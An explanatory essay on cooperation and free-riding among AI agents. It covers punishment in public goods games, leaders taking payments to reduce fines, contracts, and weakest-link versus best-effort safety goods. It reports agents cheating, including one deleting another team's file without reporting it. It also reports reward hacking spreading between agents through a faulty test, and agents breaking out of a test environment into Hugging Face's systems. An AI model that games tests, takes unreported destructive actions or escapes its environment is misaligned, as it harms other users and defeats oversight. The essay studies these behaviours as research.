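People often sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders at their own expense. This creates a further dilemma, because each person would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents would punish at their own expense. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pool, with a multiplier of r = 1.6. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another member or to add 1 to that member's total.

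The models fell into four patterns.

| Contributions over time | Models | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise or stay high | Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o | 13.7 to 18.7 | 59% to 100% |
| Collapse | o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |
| Hardly change | o3-mini, low and medium reasoning | 9.3 to 11.1 | 43% to 100% |
| Swing up and down | o1-preview; o3-mini, high reasoning | 9.2 to 12.6 | 48% to 70% |

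In the human experiment that inspired the design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the end 93% of them chose the group with sanctions. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every AI model did the reverse.

Punishment deters free-riding more strongly than rewards do in this game. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes nothing saves about 15 tokens. The others can cancel this gain by spending six tokens on punishment, whereas rewards would have to give each contributor 16 extra tokens. However, each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total earnings by four tokens, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. GPT-4o agents almost never punished, and they contributed less than Llama agents but earned more per round.

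The title attributes free-riding to reasoning because all the models in the last three rows were reasoning models. In *CoopEval*, however, newer models free-rode with or without reasoning, which weakens that explanation. The instructions also differed, with Tewolde and colleagues telling agents to maximise their own points and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues giving them no goal. GPT-4o cooperated steadily without a goal, but free-rode about 80% of the time in a single public goods game when told to maximise its points.

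Giving agents the power to punish can also fail to raise contributions. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four Qwen 2.5 agents play a standard ten-round game with and without punishment. Among people, punishment raised final contributions from about 3 to 15 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered them slightly at all six model sizes, by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens. At three of the sizes, agents tended to punish those that gave more, and only the largest model clearly targeted those that gave less. These patterns changed with the wording of the prompt, and the models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence about current models. They still give designers reason to check whom agents punish before relying on punishment.

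### Managers in mixed groups

An alternative is to give one agent the power to punish. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) formed groups of five agents from six models, leaving out a model each time. The agents could talk, and an elected manager could punish or reward them. In groups made up of copies of a single model, with no manager or communication, Grok 3 contributed in 16% of rounds and Qwen Plus never contributed. In the mixed groups with a manager, agents of every model contributed something 99% to 100% of the time.

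When Seyedin and colleagues removed the manager, cooperation hardly changed in the mixture without Qwen but fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the other five. They conclude that a group can restrain one free-rider but not two. Their figures only partly support this. One of the five mixtures contained Qwen but not Grok, and its cooperation also fell by at least 9 points. But four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing almost all the time. The number of free-riders a group can restrain seems to depend on its other members.

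The fair comparison is again with groups of copies, which cooperated 92% of the time on average when they could talk but had no manager. Judging from their figures, the six mixed groups without a manager averaged between 84% and 91%, so mixing probably reduced cooperation slightly. With a manager, mixing seems to have increased cooperation, at least for Qwen. In the comparison of different kinds of manager, Qwen agents contributed in 56% to 76% of rounds among their own copies, and in every round in the mixed groups.

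These percentages count even a one-token contribution as cooperation, so a high percentage can include small contributions. Claude agents always contributed under a Qwen manager, but they gave only 10 of their 20 tokens, compared with nearly all 20 under a Claude or Grok manager. Each setup ran only five times.

A manager also creates a new weakness, because other agents can pay it to fine them less. In *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), one agent in each group of five, the leader, could fine the others, and they could offer it money. Each group ran on a single model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. GPT-5.6 leaders that looked after their own payoff fined free-riders an average of 7.7 points when the free-riders offered nothing and 1.8 when they offered a payment. Telling leaders to put the group first reduced these fines to 2.3 and 0.7, but free-riders who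 offered a payment were still fined less.

Claude agents rarely offered payments, but their leaders had trouble setting fines at a useful level. Before payments were allowed, Claude groups earned 83 points per round when the leader pursued its own payoff, and only 66 when it was told to put the group first. They would have earned 50 if nobody had contributed, and an average of 125 if everyone had contributed everything without fines.

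Baltaji and Varshney then replaced one member with a program that never contributed and offered the leader 1 point each round. They measured the loss of that member's contribution separately from any further loss, which comes from fines and changes in how the others behave. The ranges in the table cover leaders with different instructions.

| Group | Fall in group earnings | Part not due to the missing contribution |
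|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, private records | 15% to 19% | 2 to 9 points |
| GPT-5.6, public records | 20% to 26% | 11 to 17 points |
| Claude, private records | 3% to 18% | −3 to 7 points |
| Claude, public records | 18% to 24% | 12 to 14 points |

Making contributions, offers and fines public increased the damage. GPT-5.6 agents made many more offers themselves once they could see the program's offers. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, showing individual contributions helped sustain cooperation, and some of the agents were permanent contributors. Making behaviour visible seems to spread it, even when that behaviour is free-riding.

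### Choosing rules for a mixed system

If someone can enforce them, contracts look like the most promising of these options for a group of different models. They don't require a long relationship between the agents or a leader who decides whom to fine. Having several models in the group can even help with drafting, because the group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts that agents proposed would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did.

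Acceptance is harder, since one refusal can block the agreement. If each agent independently accepts a good contract 90% of the time, all the agents in a group of three will accept it 73% of the time, in a group of ten 35% of the time, and in a group of 64 almost never. Designers should therefore test both how well the best model drafts contracts and how reliably the least capable model accepts good ones.

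The operator of a shared service could avoid this problem by making the contract a condition of access. In a group of 64 with r = 2, each contributor loses 0.97, so a payment of 0.016 from each of the 63 others would cover the loss. This would remove the veto that agents had in *CoopEval*, but the operator would need a way to verify contributions and collect payments.

A mediator could also act without unanimity, by contributing for everyone who delegates once at least 40 of the 64 agents do. If exactly 40 delegated, each would earn 0.25, and none could gain by leaving, because the mediator would stop contributing for the other 39. But the 24 outsiders would each earn 1.25, so every agent would prefer to be an outsider. The agents would have to settle who contributes, as in the threshold games.

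These tests were probably easier than many real cases because the agents had equal roles. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) let agents negotiate their own contracts in a bargaining task and found that they did poorly when their positions were unequal. Users of a shared service can differ greatly in how much they need it, so a contract that benefits one user may harm another.

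The experiments on mechanisms and punishment in this section used groups of at most seven agents. A useful next step would be to add a compulsory contract to the groups of 64 in Willis and colleagues' simulation. The users' programs would need to take the payments into account, and new programs should keep entering, including some written to exploit the contract. Comparing the results with runs of the same simulation that use one model at a time would show whether mixing models makes the contract less effective.

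## Shared safety infrastructure and its weakest and strongest contributors

Contracts are easiest to design for the linear game, where each contribution adds the same amount to the pool no matter who makes it. Many shared safety goods don't work this way, because one careless agent can compromise a system that hundreds of others have maintained, or one good checker can catch a flaw that the others missed.

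### Sum, weakest effort and best effort

Jack Hirshleifer compared three aggregation rules in 1983. In 2004, the economist Hal Varian applied them to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using the walls of a city to illustrate them.

| Rule | City walls | Safety good |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | One wall, as strong as the builders' total work makes it | Shared capacity for testing AI systems |
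| Weakest effort | One wall of uneven height, which fails at its lowest point | A common system that one careless agent can spoil |
| Best effort | Several walls, of which only the highest counts | A check for a flaw that one good reviewer can catch |

In Varian's model, each agent chooses how much effort to put in. It gains v if the system works and pays c for each unit of its own effort:

expected payoff = v × P(F) − c × own effort

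F is the combined effort under one of the three rules, and P is the probability that the system works. Each further unit of F raises P by less than the one before, so an agent stops adding effort once the burden of another unit would outweigh its benefit.

Suppose five agents each value a working system at 10, and P = 1 − e^(−F). An agent working alone then stops when the system's reliability reaches 1 − c/10. The table compares five agents with equal costs to five with unequal costs but the same average.

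| Cost per unit of effort | Reliability, sum | Reliability, weakest effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for everyone | 70% | 70% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 90% | 50% |

Under the sum rule, the agent with a cost of 1 keeps working after the others would have stopped, so it does all the work and the others free-ride. Under the weakest-effort rule, no agent gains by doing more than the least willing one, which stops at 50%, so 50% is the best the five can reach without an agreement. Every lower level of effort, including none, is also stable, because one agent achieves nothing by working harder than the rest.

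Under best effort, Varian again expects the agent with the lowest cost to do the work, which would make the system 90% reliable. In this example, however, the agent with a cost of 3 could do it instead. The lowest-cost agent would then get a 70% reliable system, worth 7 on average, without any effort. If it provided 90% reliability itself, it would be left with only 6.7 after subtracting its costs.

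Varian also shows that adding identical agents doesn't change reliability under the sum or weakest-effort rules. If agents' costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include one with very low costs, which makes the group more reliable under the sum rule, and one with very high costs, which makes it less reliable under the weakest-effort rule. These agents differ in resources, though, and all follow the same selfish decision rule.

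People seem to respond to the rules much as the theory predicts. In laboratory experiments, *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free-riding when the weakest effort determined how much of the good was provided, and the most when the best effort did.

### Five models with different cheating rates

AI agents also differ in how reliably they follow rules, whatever their incentives. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. The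 agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The cache is a weakest-effort good because the other agents' care couldn't bring the file back.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The five rates average 25.3%.

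Suppose one agent of each model works on a shared system, and each cheats at its own rate, independently of the others. The probability that all five behave is

0.992 × 0.959 × 0.920 × 0.491 × 0.372 ≈ 0.16

and the probability that all five cheat is

0.008 × 0.041 × 0.080 × 0.509 × 0.628 ≈ 0.000008

| | All five must behave: success | One honest agent is enough: failure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent of each model | 16% | 0.001% |
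| Five agents that each cheat 25.3% of the time | 23% | 0.1% |
| Five groups of copies, one for each model (average) | 49% | 2.6% |

The first two rows have the same average rate and differ only in spread. Numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so spread makes it less likely that all five agents behave and also that all five cheat. Spread therefore harms a system that needs every agent to behave and helps one that needs only one honest agent. Under the sum rule it makes no difference, because both groups have 3.7 honest agents on average.

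The last row is again the fair comparison for mixing. Mixing puts a Gemini 3.8 Flash agent and a Grok agent into every group, and they make most groups fail when every agent has to behave. It also puts a very reliable agent into every group, which helps when one honest agent is enough. Both effects are larger than those of spread.

Composition matters even more for the weakest-effort good. Replacing Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash with two more copies of GPT-6.2 Astra would raise the mixed group's success rate from 16% to 86%.

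These numbers are only illustrative. Gray Swan's scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, which many real tasks may not, so the rates do not predict how often an agent would damage a particular system. Measured rates can also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to detect cheating in its own tests, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, and there is evidence against it.

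### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only forbidden code could pass it. When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. Other agents could first open a record of their teammates' work. Of those that found a cheat labelled "accepted" there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that found only honest work.

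If five such agents worked as a team but acted independently at the 7% rate, all five would behave 70% of the time, and all five would cheat about twice in a million cases. But if the record shows any cheat as accepted, whoever cheated carries on, and each of the others copies it with a probability of 94%, then all five cheat in the second round about 24% of the time. This copying does little further harm to a weakest-effort good, which the first cheat had already spoiled, but it removes nearly all of a best-effort good's protection.

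Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. A team with one such agent keeps an honest member however many others cheat. This is a good argument for using different models when safety depends on the best effort in the team, although the benefit depends on having picked the right model.

An honest agent can also change what the others do. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 Luna agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning about the faulty test, and two did after two warnings. But if the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

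In larger networks of 256 Luna agents, each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Cheating reached 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Vaid planted 64 honest agents in each network. After three rounds, 12% of the other agents were cheating when the honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

### Models that fail together

Agents can also fail together without any contact, because they find the same things difficult. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate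 models, even when they came from different companies.

What counts under best effort is how often every checker is wrong at once, whether or not their wrong answers match. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli uses a standard formula to work out how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

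effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The same correlation would change the cheating example a great deal. Suppose some tasks tempt agents more than others, so that the chance of cheating varies from task to task but is the same for all five agents, with an average of 25.3%. The middle row of the table assumes that this chance follows a beta distribution, a common choice for a probability that varies, with a correlation of 0.39. (Applied to Kohli's judges, this model predicts that all nine would be wrong on 47 items and right on 288. The actual numbers were 51 and 290.)

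| Five agents that cheat 25.3% of the time | All five must behave: success | One honest agent is enough: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23% | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 48% | 5.5% |
| Always act alike | 75% | 25% |

Correlation makes the best-effort check fail about fifty times as often. It also removes most of the benefit of adding checkers. With this correlation, going from five agents to ten would only about halve how often they all cheat, to 2.6% of cases, whereas ten independent agents would all cheat in about one case in a million.

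For the weakest-effort good, it is better for agents' lapses to coincide, because once one agent has spoiled the system, lapses by four others do no further damage. This is a reason to use the same reliable model for all the work on a shared system, and other models to check that work. However, the correlation of 0.39 comes from questions about language, and the figure for cheating could be higher or lower. Gray Swan could estimate it by counting how often different models cheat in the same scenarios.

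When many separate organisations rely on one model, coinciding errors cause a different kind of harm. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used one model, 75% would get none. With a different model at each firm, about 20% still got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates. Using different models avoided most of the harm from relying on one, but still left far more applicants without an interview than independent rankings would.

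A safety failure can repeat across copies in the same way. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, write that hundreds of agents took part and that few refused. A single agent could not have stopped the others by refusing, but it might have stopped them by alerting a person.

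Best effort also works only if somebody can recognise the best contribution. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The 98.4% is less impressive than it looks, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a correct answer about as often. A majority vote is a threshold rule, since eight of the 15 models must agree on the right answer. Software checks are closer to best effort, because a checker that finds a flaw can often prove it with a working attack.

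Designers can reduce correlated errors by choosing models that construct their answers differently. Tieman and Markou measured this difference across 38 models by testing how well pairs of answers compress together as computer files. Groups of five models that differed most by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not reduce shared errors once this measure was held constant. The gain is modest, but it supports choosing models by how they fail instead of simply buying from several companies.

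### Crawlers on small code-hosting sites

The opening example of assistants overloading an online service closely resembles a real case. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, Drew DeVault (2025) wrote that he was spending 20% to 100% of his time each week defending SourceHut, the small code-hosting site he founded, against AI crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk for language models. He complained that the crawlers ignored the file in which a site states what they may download, and that they requested every page of every project's history, including pages that take a server a lot of work to produce. SourceHut (2026) was still reporting outages caused by crawlers in August 2026.

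K. Ryabitsev-Prime, who deals with the same problem on servers for Linux developers, compares it to overfishing and overgrazing.

Diversity among the crawlers seems to have mattered very little. A site fails when the total number of requests exceeds what its server can handle. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests per second and people already send 40. Ten crawlers that send 10 each would overload it, and so would one that sends 55 and nine that send 5 each, because both groups add 100 requests per second. The site's operator would benefit from fewer crawlers or from crawlers that sent fewer requests, but not from crawlers that were more alike.

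Differences between crawlers could even help, if the site's operator could see them. According to *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025), SourceHut's terms allow automated downloads for archives and open research, so the site has reason to treat some crawlers better than others. But the aggressive crawlers pose as ordinary browsers and spread their requests over tens of thousands of internet addresses. One company's crawler can therefore look like many different visitors, which makes it hard to limit without also affecting real people.

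Some of the load probably comes from crawlers downloading the same pages. If five companies each download every page of a site, they send five times as many requests as one shared copy would need. A shared copy would be a best-effort good, because one complete and recent version is enough for everybody, but it would also encourage free-riding.

### Software flaws found faster than people can fix them

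AI models have become very good at finding security flaws, and the people who maintain free software have to deal with the reports. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, gives companies and researchers access to its models to find such flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a November count by the security firm VulnCheck, in which Anthropic had 37,966 findings and had listed 7,349 of them publicly.

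| Publicly listed findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

The backlog was growing quickly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 more fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that the list covers only open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own products without any public record, so 217 is too low for the project as a whole.

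People's time is the bottleneck both for those who report flaws and for those who receive the reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate flaws in October, of which the company's staff had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. According to Poireault, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, found that 19 of the first 34 reports he examined did not describe security flaws, and he had confirmed six as minor flaws.

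All three aggregation rules apply here at different stages. Finding a flaw is a best-effort good, because the second person to report it adds almost nothing. Reviewing and fixing depend on the sum of the maintainers' hours. The finished program is closer to a weakest-effort good, because an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw.

Maintainers have more work when different people report the same bugs. In TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable*, Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, blames much of the overload on "different people finding the same things with the same tools". In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau says that reports to the Linux security list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He says most are now correct, but duplicates arrive daily, which had never happened before. He adds that the tools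 behind two identical reports may differ slightly. This would be expected if different models tend to notice and miss the same bugs.

More varied tools would not shorten the queue, however. Suppose ten researchers send 20 reports each, and a report takes an hour to read and a flaw five hours to fix. The maintainers need 200 hours to read the reports. Fixing every flaw takes another 100 hours if all ten researchers report the same 20 flaws, or 1,000 hours if every report describes a different one. With only 300 hours available, the maintainers fix 20 flaws in either case. Variety would help by letting them choose the 20 most serious flaws, but they could fix more only with more hours or better reports.

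Duplicate reports do carry some useful information. According to the Linux documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers using AI often find the same flaw on the same day. Attackers with similar tools could find it just as quickly, so maintainers have good reason to fix the flaws with the most duplicate reports first.
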